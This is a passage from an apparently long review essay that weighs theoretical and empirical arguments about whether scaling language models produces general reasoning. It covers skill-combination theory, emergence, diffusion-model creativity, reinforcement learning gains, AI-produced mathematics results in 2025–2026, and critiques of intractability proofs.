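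Some evidence suggests that different language models acquire skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at intervals during pretraining. The 91 tasks ranged from copying a word to multistep arithmetic. They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. The average rank correlation between models was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Copying came first, then simple operations on strings and finding facts in a passage, then logical operations, and multistep arithmetic came late. Tasks that combined two operations mostly came after the operations themselves.

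This fits the idea that training builds skills out of simpler ones. But the regularity disappears if one measures progress relative to each model's own best score, and scores on some combinations that involved reversing a word stayed near zero throughout.

### A theory of combined skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to derive a model's skills mathematically from its loss. They take the scaling law as given and do not analyse training. They use a graph that links each short text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. One of their examples is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

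To measure understanding, Arora and Goyal imagine adding a multiple-choice question to each text, such as which of two groups feared violence. A person is certain of the answer, so a model that splits its probability evenly between the two groups has an excess loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that question. They assume that the average loss on these questions stays close to the model's excess loss on ordinary text. They also assume random mixing, meaning each text requires k skills drawn at random from the full list.

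A low average loss could still hide complete failure at some skills if the mistakes all fell on the texts that need them. Arora and Goyal prove that random mixing limits this. If the model makes mistakes on a share θ of texts, then all but a share α of the skills fail on at most β × θ of their own texts, whenever

k × θ × [βα × ln β + (1 − βα) × ln((1 − βα) / (1 − α))] > −θ × ln θ − (1 − θ) × ln(1 − θ)

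The right side measures how many ways the mistakes could be distributed over the texts. The left side measures how unlikely random mixing is to link the mistakes in any one of those distributions so heavily to a share α of the skills. When the left side is larger, the graph almost certainly contains no such concentration. The table gives the results for texts that need eight skills each, excluding the worst 20 per cent of skills.

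| Share of all texts with a mistake | Highest failure rate among the other 80 per cent of skills |
|---|---|
| 30% | 78% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 17% |

In their scheme, the share of texts with a mistake is at most twice the excess loss. The refitted formula gives Chinchilla an excess loss of about 0.15 nats, which puts it in the first row, where the guarantee is weak.

The same method covers combinations of skills. Joining two texts makes a longer one that requires 2k random skills, or k random pairs. If the excess loss halves, the share of joined texts with a mistake is no larger than the share of single texts with a mistake was before. The inequality then gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills as it did before for single skills. With the exponents published in 2022, halving the excess loss takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which is a hundred times the computation.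 A second hundredfold increase in computation extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a third to groups of eight.

Arora and Goyal use an example with 10,000 skills and a model that handles them individually after training on 10 billion tokens. A model with a thousand times the parameters and data would handle most groups of eight skills. There are 10^32 of these groups, counting different orders separately, and only 10^13 tokens of training text, so the larger model could have seen at most a tiny fraction of the groups.

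This result depends on random mixing. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of texts are mathematical and that only these need deduction. A model could fail on all of them and get everything else right, so it would make mistakes on only 5 per cent of texts but have no ability to deduce. Random mixing excludes this case because it makes some texts of every kind need deduction. Arora and Goyal allow separate clusters for subjects such as mathematics and news, but they concede that their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each cluster.

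Even with perfect mixing, the guarantee covers most skills but no particular skill. If each text needs eight of 10,000 skills, only about 5 per cent of texts need at least one of any given 60. A model that makes mistakes on 5 per cent of texts could therefore fail every time it needed one of those 60 skills, and they could be the ones that matter for reasoning.

### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur et al., 2023) tests whether models can combine skills in ways they have not seen. It picks k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or a simple deductive argument, and one of 100 topics, such as sewing. The model has to write a passage on the topic that uses all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Each model got three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

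| Model | Full marks, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 28% | 2% | 0% | |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% |

To find out whether GPT-4 could have copied these combinations, Yu and colleagues removed the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. GPT-4's score for five skills fell to 12 per cent. They then estimated how many of the possible combinations a large public text collection could contain. By their estimate, the remaining skills appear on average in at most 1.44 per cent of its sentences and the topics on average in at most 0.22 per cent, and there are at most about 50 billion sentences:

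0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

At most about 7 per cent of the combinations should occur in the collection, so at least 5 percentage points of GPT-4's 12 per cent score must come from combinations that are not in it. For six skills, the estimate is 0.1 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 8 per cent.

These are strong results for 2023, but the estimate depends on skills occurring independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. It also uses the public collection as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. The results support the theory's conclusion that models can handle unseen combinations, but they don't test the assumption of random mixing behind that conclusion.

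### What a generally competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves a theorem that relates prediction to ability, but doesn't show that the first produces the second. The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal, observes the state of its environment and chooses actions. A world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Goals consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

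Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can then calculate every P with an error of at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose an action opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and the agent can aim for either at most r openings in 100 attempts or more than r. The best choice switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches about 30, so we can infer the probability from where the agent switches, whether or not the agent represents it as a number.

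For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. With n = 10,001, it is at most 0.0075. But if P is 0.01 and n is 101, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so a competent agent need not know that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without a world model.

The theorem states that if an agent can achieve a wide range of long-term goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment. It doesn't follow that training produces such an agent, or that a system with an accurate model can use it. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game, but knowing them doesn't make anyone a good player. Step 5 requires a proof that a low prediction loss leads to competence, but this theorem assumes competence.

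If anything, the theorem adds a requirement. Richens and colleagues point out that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Their proof covers only environments the agent can fully observe, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend it to partly hidden ones.

### Sudden abilities and attempts to forecast them

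Even without a proof, researchers can measure how ability changes as the loss falls. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included following a logical argument and understanding figures of speech. On some tests, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, which suggested that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

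In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all are right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability 0.5, it gets 0.1 per cent of answers right. That share rises to 11 per cent at a probability of 0.8, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump in whole answers. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount, the jump in arithmetic by GPT models disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong. Schaeffer's group could also create jumps in image tasks by changing the score.

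That explained many jumps but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises later work as showing that a careful choice of score removes only some of the irregularity. The jump is also real for someone who needs the whole answer to be right, even if the underlying progress was smooth.

Forecasters then tried to predict task scores from the pretraining loss with simple curves such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

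*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used this approach. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

The measured relationship between loss and task performance can also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared question-answering scores at equal loss for models trained on two text collections. The collection that looked better changed when they measured loss on computer code instead of web text. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which offered a different number of answer choices. In a third case a trend seemed absent only because the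 models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues stress that their figure describes current practice and that better methods may raise it. Encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have similar losses, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. This makes loss a useful measure of ability for a fixed dataset. But the relationship between loss and ability still has to be measured, and no one can measure it below the lowest loss reached so far. If every existing model scores at chance on a task, these measurements can't be used to predict when that will change.

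Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also base an objection on unpredictability. They argue that the claim about new abilities can't be shown to be false unless its defenders name the abilities in advance. If emergence is unpredictable by definition, any new ability counts in favour of the claim, and defenders can always blame a missing one on insufficient scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also ask researchers to register their tests and scoring methods beforehand.

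Some proponents have come close to making such a forecast. In 2020 Branwen expected models to solve WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles like Winograd's, by about 10 trillion parameters. That prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong, although it concerned a benchmark on which models were already improving. A forecast for step 5 would have to name a kind of reasoning that current models lack, the loss at which it should appear and the score that would count as success.

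Choosing a test for such a forecast is also hard. In people, scores on different reasoning tests tend to rise and fall together, which is the main reason to think the tests measure a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that this pattern was missing when commentators gave IQ tests to language models and reported a score of 150 for GPT-4. A correctly forecast score on one test would therefore be weaker evidence of general reasoning in a model than the same score would be in a person.

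## Accounting for ideas the training data do not contain

Step 6 of the argument, that the ability extends to ideas absent from the training data, is usually discussed as a question about creativity, which covers at least three achievements. The first is combining known parts in a new way, as GPT-4 did when it used an unlikely set of skills together in a text about sewing. The second is finding a new solution that a fixed procedure can check, such as a proof of an open conjecture. The third is forming a new concept, as mathematicians did when they introduced negative numbers.

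New combinations, solutions to checkable problems and new concepts would each need a different proof. For a new combination, the proof has to show that the parts occur in the training data, the whole does not, and the whole obeys some rule that makes it sensible. For a checkable problem, the solution has to pass the check and must not have been available in training. There is no agreed formal test for a new concept. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden similarly distinguished combinational, exploratory and transformative creativity.

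If solutions to a problem can be checked, a system can in principle find one that its training data do not contain. A program that lists every possible text in order of length and checks each one will eventually find any proof that exists. Like trying every program, this is infeasible in practice, so a network's success depends on how much probability it gives to the few texts that solve the problem.

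### Why an ideal image model would only copy

The best mathematical account of new combinations concerns diffusion models, which generate images. A diffusion model learns to estimate a clean image from a copy with random noise added. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a paradox. With a finite training set, a formula gives the estimate that minimises the training loss. Leaving out a rescaling, it is

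best estimate = sum over training images of (weight × image)

where each weight is proportional to e^(−distance² / 2σ²). The distance is between the noisy picture and that training image, and σ measures the noise that remains. Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, black (0) and white (1), and the noisy pixel is at 0.6. When σ is 1, white has a weight of 0.52, so the estimate is an even grey. When σ is 0.1, white has a weight of 0.99995. Each step moves the picture towards the image with the larger weight, which increases that weight further, and the process ends exactly on a training image.

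A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly therefore could not produce anything new. Real models produce new images, so something must keep them from reaching the minimum. Kamb and Ganguli point to two properties of convolutional networks. One is locality, meaning the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a small patch around it. The other is translation symmetry, meaning the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies in the image.

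They then derive the best estimate that a network with these restrictions can make. With translation symmetry alone, the model could produce only shifted copies of its training images. With locality alone, the formula applies to each patch separately, so distant patches can resemble different training images. With both, each patch can resemble a training patch from any position. The result is a mosaic of training patches in which neighbouring patches must match where they overlap.

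Their simplest example has one all-black and one all-white training image, and 3-by-3-pixel patches. The ideal model can produce only those two images. The restricted model can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this condition. If the edges wrap around, a 32-by-32-pixel picture allows about 4.9 million striped patterns, and other shapes also qualify.

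The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli measured how the patch size shrinks during generation, then gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise. On four collections of small images, the formula accounted for a median of 89 to 96 per cent of the variation in pixel values, depending on the network and the collection. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation for one leg does not depend on how many others there are.

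Many image models also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture and so breaks the assumption of locality. For one such model the figure fell to 77 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a formula that only memorises. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognisable object, and the theory does not explain how.

This result both supports and weakens the scaling argument. It proves that gradient training can yield an exponential number of new combinations, but the novelty comes from a restriction on the network. A larger, less restricted network that fitted its training images perfectly would not produce these new combinations. More training images would help, since a mosaic is only one way to avoid copying, and a model with enough data may learn the general pattern instead.

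### What next-token training misses

Language models raise a different problem, because good combinations often require planning. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a pun as an example: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer comes last, but the joke's writer must think of it before choosing shoes and spies.

They turned this into four small tasks with exact scoring. In the first, the model learns a hidden network of parents and children from examples and must produce new triplets of two siblings followed by their parent. In the second, it must produce triangles, meaning three points that are all linked to each other in a hidden network. In the other two, it writes a shuffled list of links that must form a single ring or a single line when put in order. The score is the share of outputs that follow the rule, are not in the training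 data and do not repeat each other.

Next-token training handles the sibling task badly because the model predicts the parent after seeing both siblings. That is easy, since the parent is the only point linked to both, and the model never has to learn to choose a parent first. As a result, it has to learn to predict the second sibling directly from the first. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings, but a model that chose the parent first would need to learn only the 5,000 links between parents and children.

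Putting the parent first would make this task easier for next-token training, but the other three tasks have no such order. The argument concerns the amount of data and does not prove impossibility. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows.

One of two changes that helped was training the model to predict several tokens at once without seeing the earlier ones. This raised the scores of Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks, mainly because the model copied fewer training examples. Small transformers gained much less, though a small diffusion model for text did up to five times better than a next-token transformer of similar size.

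The other change was to put a meaningless random string before each training example and a new one before each output. Developers normally get variety by choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. With the random strings, the models produced varied, original answers even when they always chose the most probable token. Nagarajan and colleagues do not know why this works. They suggest that a random start may let the model follow one plan instead of averaging over many at every token.

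All four tasks require the model to produce more examples of a pattern it has already seen, so they test new combinations only in a narrow sense. A method that struggles with them will probably struggle with harder tasks of the same kind. However, the experiments used only imitation, and developers now add reinforcement learning.

### Rewards in place of examples

Reinforcement learning removes the need for someone to have written the solution down. The update after each attempt is

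new w = old w + η × reward × (derivative of the log-probability of the attempt with respect to w)

Reinforcement learning makes a successful attempt more probable whether or not anything like it appears in human text. An attempt with a reward of 0 does not change the network. Many methods first subtract the average reward of the batch, but if every attempt fails, that average is also 0 and the network still does not change.

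The model has nothing to learn from until it produces a correct solution. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a million, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing one, so the model needs, on average, a thousand batches to produce one. If the probability is one in a hundred, each batch contains about ten correct solutions.

Partial credit greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to find a solution. Suppose a solution takes six steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, so it gets all six right one time in a million. If a checker can score each step separately, about ten attempts per step, or 60 in total, are enough. Training on easier problems first can have a similar effect, because it raises the chance of success on harder problems that share the same steps. The hidden parity became learnable for the same reason once the training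 text included its intermediate results.

Researchers disagree about how far training with checkable rewards takes a model beyond what it learned in pretraining. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models trained this way beat their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers.

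An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable but narrower, so that it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model solves 10 on average. From nine attempts on, the base model solves more on average, and with 100 attempts it solves almost all of them.

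By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model could gain new reasoning patterns by imitating a stronger model, though the stronger model already had those patterns.

By contrast, *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reported that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that solved some problems the base model failed on no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training with a curriculum produced gains beyond the base model.

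Part of this dispute is about what "beyond the base model" means. Softmax gives every token some probability, so the base model has some chance of producing any solution, and the phrase can't mean that the chance was zero. If training raises the chance from one in a million to one in two, the ability will almost certainly look new when the base model is given 1,000 attempts, and sharpened when it is given ten million. Either way, the increase matters to someone who wants the problem solved. It is harder to explain how training can produce such an increase when the model almost never sees a success to learn from. The most likely explanation is that progress on easier problems carries over to harder ones.

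### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics offers the cleanest tests of the second kind of creativity because a computer can check proofs written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. These checks show whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed.

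Bloom later helped build a stricter test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures that he chose for their difficulty and interest, all open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a proof or disproof in Lean. Four of the first five models solved none. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two, for $218 and $247.

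Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and found three more solutions.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Including failed attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Most of the other problems received two to five attempts, too few to show that they are beyond the model's ability, since a model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time.

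No one had published a solution to any of these problems before the models' training data ended, so Astra can't have memorised a solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI.

OpenAI's own results are more numerous and harder to assess. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that an internal version of Astra found using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

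On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for every family. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

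Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in the AI mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he expects errors among the rest, some perhaps serious. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

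Even a Lean proof can leave doubts about what someone has proved. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the work took 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and checking. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which OpenAI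 denies.

The most surprising claim came on 26 October, when OpenAI said that a model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day. The two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to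 organise an independent review. OpenAI has not released its 1,147-page proof of a third claim, that the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics have a rigorous mathematical basis.

### What search and checking contribute

None of these results came from a network answering in a single attempt. Epoch AI's agent can run code, consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, delegate work to copies of itself, and submit proofs to the checker until one passes or the budget runs out.

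With a reliable checker, repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right, and the checker will identify it. Without the checker, a person would have to search through 100 plausible proofs, most of them wrong.

But checking can't replace the network. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 100 attempts will produce a success only 0.01 per cent of the time, and blind search would have almost no chance. Astra proved problem 126 in all four of its attempts, so its training had made useful approaches far more likely than they would be in a blind search.

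These results therefore support the broad claim more strongly than the pretraining claim. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October manuscripts or published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and search each contributed.

### New concepts

A proof checker does not directly reward a new concept, because it accepts a proof whether a defined term is used or written out in full. Writing terms out can make the proof much longer. If 20 definitions are built up from a single term, each using the previous one twice, the last one written out in full contains about a million copies of that term. A good concept shortens long proofs enough for a limited search to find them. One possible measure of a concept's value is therefore how much its definition shortens the proofs of many different theorems, including ones that nobody had in mind when it was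 introduced.

Nobody has yet applied such a measure to the results of 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results use ideas from recent papers without proper citation, which suggests that these results combine known methods in new ways. But OpenAI says that its model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May has already inspired further work. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the October problems, because the questions were so specific or ran against expert opinion. Choosing a fruitful question is closer to forming a concept than answering one is. OpenAI did not respond when asked about the source of the problems.

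The evidence also includes whether other people can use an idea, and even specialists find many of the manuscripts hard to read. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the exponential time hypothesis, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the thinking behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution.

A more controlled test would use a concept whose history is known. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1905 and see whether it arrives at special relativity. They would have to decide in advance how much of the theory counts as new, because Lorentz had already published its central equations without Einstein's interpretation of them.

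## Testing the claimed proofs that learning cannot reach general intelligence

The lack of a proof that scaling works does not show that it fails. Some researchers claim to have proved that it must fail, and their proofs need the same scrutiny as claimed proofs that it works. A useful check is whether the same reasoning would show that people can't learn either.

### The intractability theorem

The most developed claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the time and data required become astronomical in realistically complex situations.

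They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who learns from examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it. Her conditions are ideal. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a program that behaves like a human exists. Situations and behaviours are strings of bits. She has to find a program of at most K bits for which

probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ chance + ε(n)

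Here n is the length of the situation in bits, and chance is the share of all possible behaviours that would be human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If situations have 1,000 bits, only one of two possible behaviours is human-like, and ε(n) = 1/n, then a program that is right 50.1 per cent of the time is good enough. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, and her chance of finding one may be similarly small.

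Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To show that no fast method solves it, they use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver receives examples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two cases holds. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would do it as follows:

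1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method with K = k.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples. A few million are enough to tell 50.1 per cent from 50.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If it beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the method has to find one that at least beats chance, and otherwise no program beats chance. A fast method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most theorists believe is impossible even for algorithms that make random choices.

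Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this theorem that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that do not approximate human behaviour. They add that learning separate abilities and combining them can't help, because that would be a fast method for the whole problem, which the theorem rules out.

### Where the distribution changes

The reduction is valid for the formal problem, but its first step gives the learner examples that may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to two uses of the symbol D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The proof shows that every fast learner fails on some such distribution, whereas the conclusion about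 AI requires that learners fail on human behaviour in particular.

For example, suppose each label is one bit produced by a cipher with a secret key. A learner that handles language and photographs perfectly would still fail to predict these labels, so it would not solve AI-by-Learning as the proof defines it, although nobody would count this failure against its intelligence.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also rule out tasks that computers can already do. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same mathematics "proves" that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet networks have done this successfully since 2012. The argument would apply equally to judging whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which takes only a few lines of code.

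The low bar that van Rooij and colleagues set, beating chance at producing human-like behaviour, also counts against their conclusion. They say that existing systems fail to meet it, but a language model appears to meet it on text, where the situation is a passage and the behaviour is the next token. If 500 of 50,000 tokens would be human-like continuations, chance is 1 per cent. Chinchilla's estimated loss implies that it would pick the writer's actual token at least 14 per cent of the time. One model can't refute a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit, but this example shows that beating chance is easy.

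They also write that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". Such a system could still be right nearly always. There are about 10^301 different situations that can be encoded in 1,000 bits, so a system that is right in 99.9% of them is wrong in about 10^298.

Van Rooij and colleagues have no known reply to Guerzhoy. The closest thing to one is a point Guerzhoy attributes to both their paper and van Rooij herself, which is that the proof covers only distributions a fast program can sample from, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that such distributions can still include strings no person would produce and behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that recovering it is infeasible.

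### Trying to repair the proof

One possible repair is to find human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, so some of their behaviour may be as unpredictable as the output of a cipher. Guerzhoy gives the example of someone encrypting messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used only once. No learner can predict the encrypted text without the pad. But the task is hard only because the data omit the pad, so we learn little about intelligence when a learner fails at it.

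More natural examples may be easier to learn. People have limited working memory, so they often carry out long algorithms on paper. If the data include what they wrote, the learner sees the intermediate steps, and seeing such steps made the hidden parity learnable. If the data include a program for the algorithm, the task may be easier still. A repaired proof would have to identify behaviour that is hard to learn even with such records, and show that learning it matters.

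It would also have to deal with inductive bias. Guerzhoy accepts that leaving this out is not directly an error in the existing proof. But once the distribution is restricted to human behaviour, a learner whose biases suit that behaviour could succeed where a blind search would fail, as convolutional networks do on photographs. Neerlandistiek (2024), a website on Dutch language and literature, reports a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification matters because any actual network brings such assumptions.

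Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. The distribution might still be intractable, but proving that it is would require a mathematical description of human behaviour. A positive theorem about language models would likewise require a mathematical description of human text.

### Would the theorem rule out people?

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation, so their theorem applies to children too. No child could solve AI-by-Learning for every distribution in the proof. Yet children learn to behave like the people around them, presumably because human behaviour is not a worst case and children are born with suitable biases.

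A defender of the theorem can reply that evolution did the hard part, but then evolution's success needs explaining. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is persuasive against a claim about every physical process. It is weaker against the formal problem, which requires matching a given set of behaviours, because evolution only had to produce some sufficiently capable creature.

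That difference also limits what the theorem could show about AI. The formal problem does not cover a system trained by reinforcement learning, which can become good at mathematics without imitating mathematicians.

Similar theorems apply to the study of the mind. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes proofs by Patricia Rich, a co-author of the 2024 paper, and colleagues. The proofs concern a scientist who tries to infer how a mind works from its behaviour and inner workings. This problem is NP-hard if the length of the explanation has a fixed limit, and no computer can solve it in general if there is no limit. Van Rooij and colleagues take these results as a reason to do cognitive science slowly and carefully, but careful work doesn't make an NP-hard problem tractable in the worst case. If they still expect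 cognitive science to make progress, they must think the minds it studies are easier to explain than the worst case, and an AI developer can make the same assumption about human behaviour.

### Syllogisms

A narrower claim concerns syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises that share a term. For example, from "some lawyers are presidents" and "no presidents are scientists", it follows that some lawyers are not scientists. Syllogisms have 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid. In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) say that a system reasons at the symbolic level if it recognises every valid form and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one, even on inputs unlike its training data. They argue that more data and training time cannot guarantee this.

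They tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms, written in four ways, and checked its explanations as well as its decisions.

| Terms in the syllogism | Right decision, right explanation | Right decision, wrong explanation | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 239 | 16 | 1 |
| Double words | 234 | 21 | 1 |
| Single letters | 236 | 15 | 5 |
| Long random strings | 231 | 25 | 0 |

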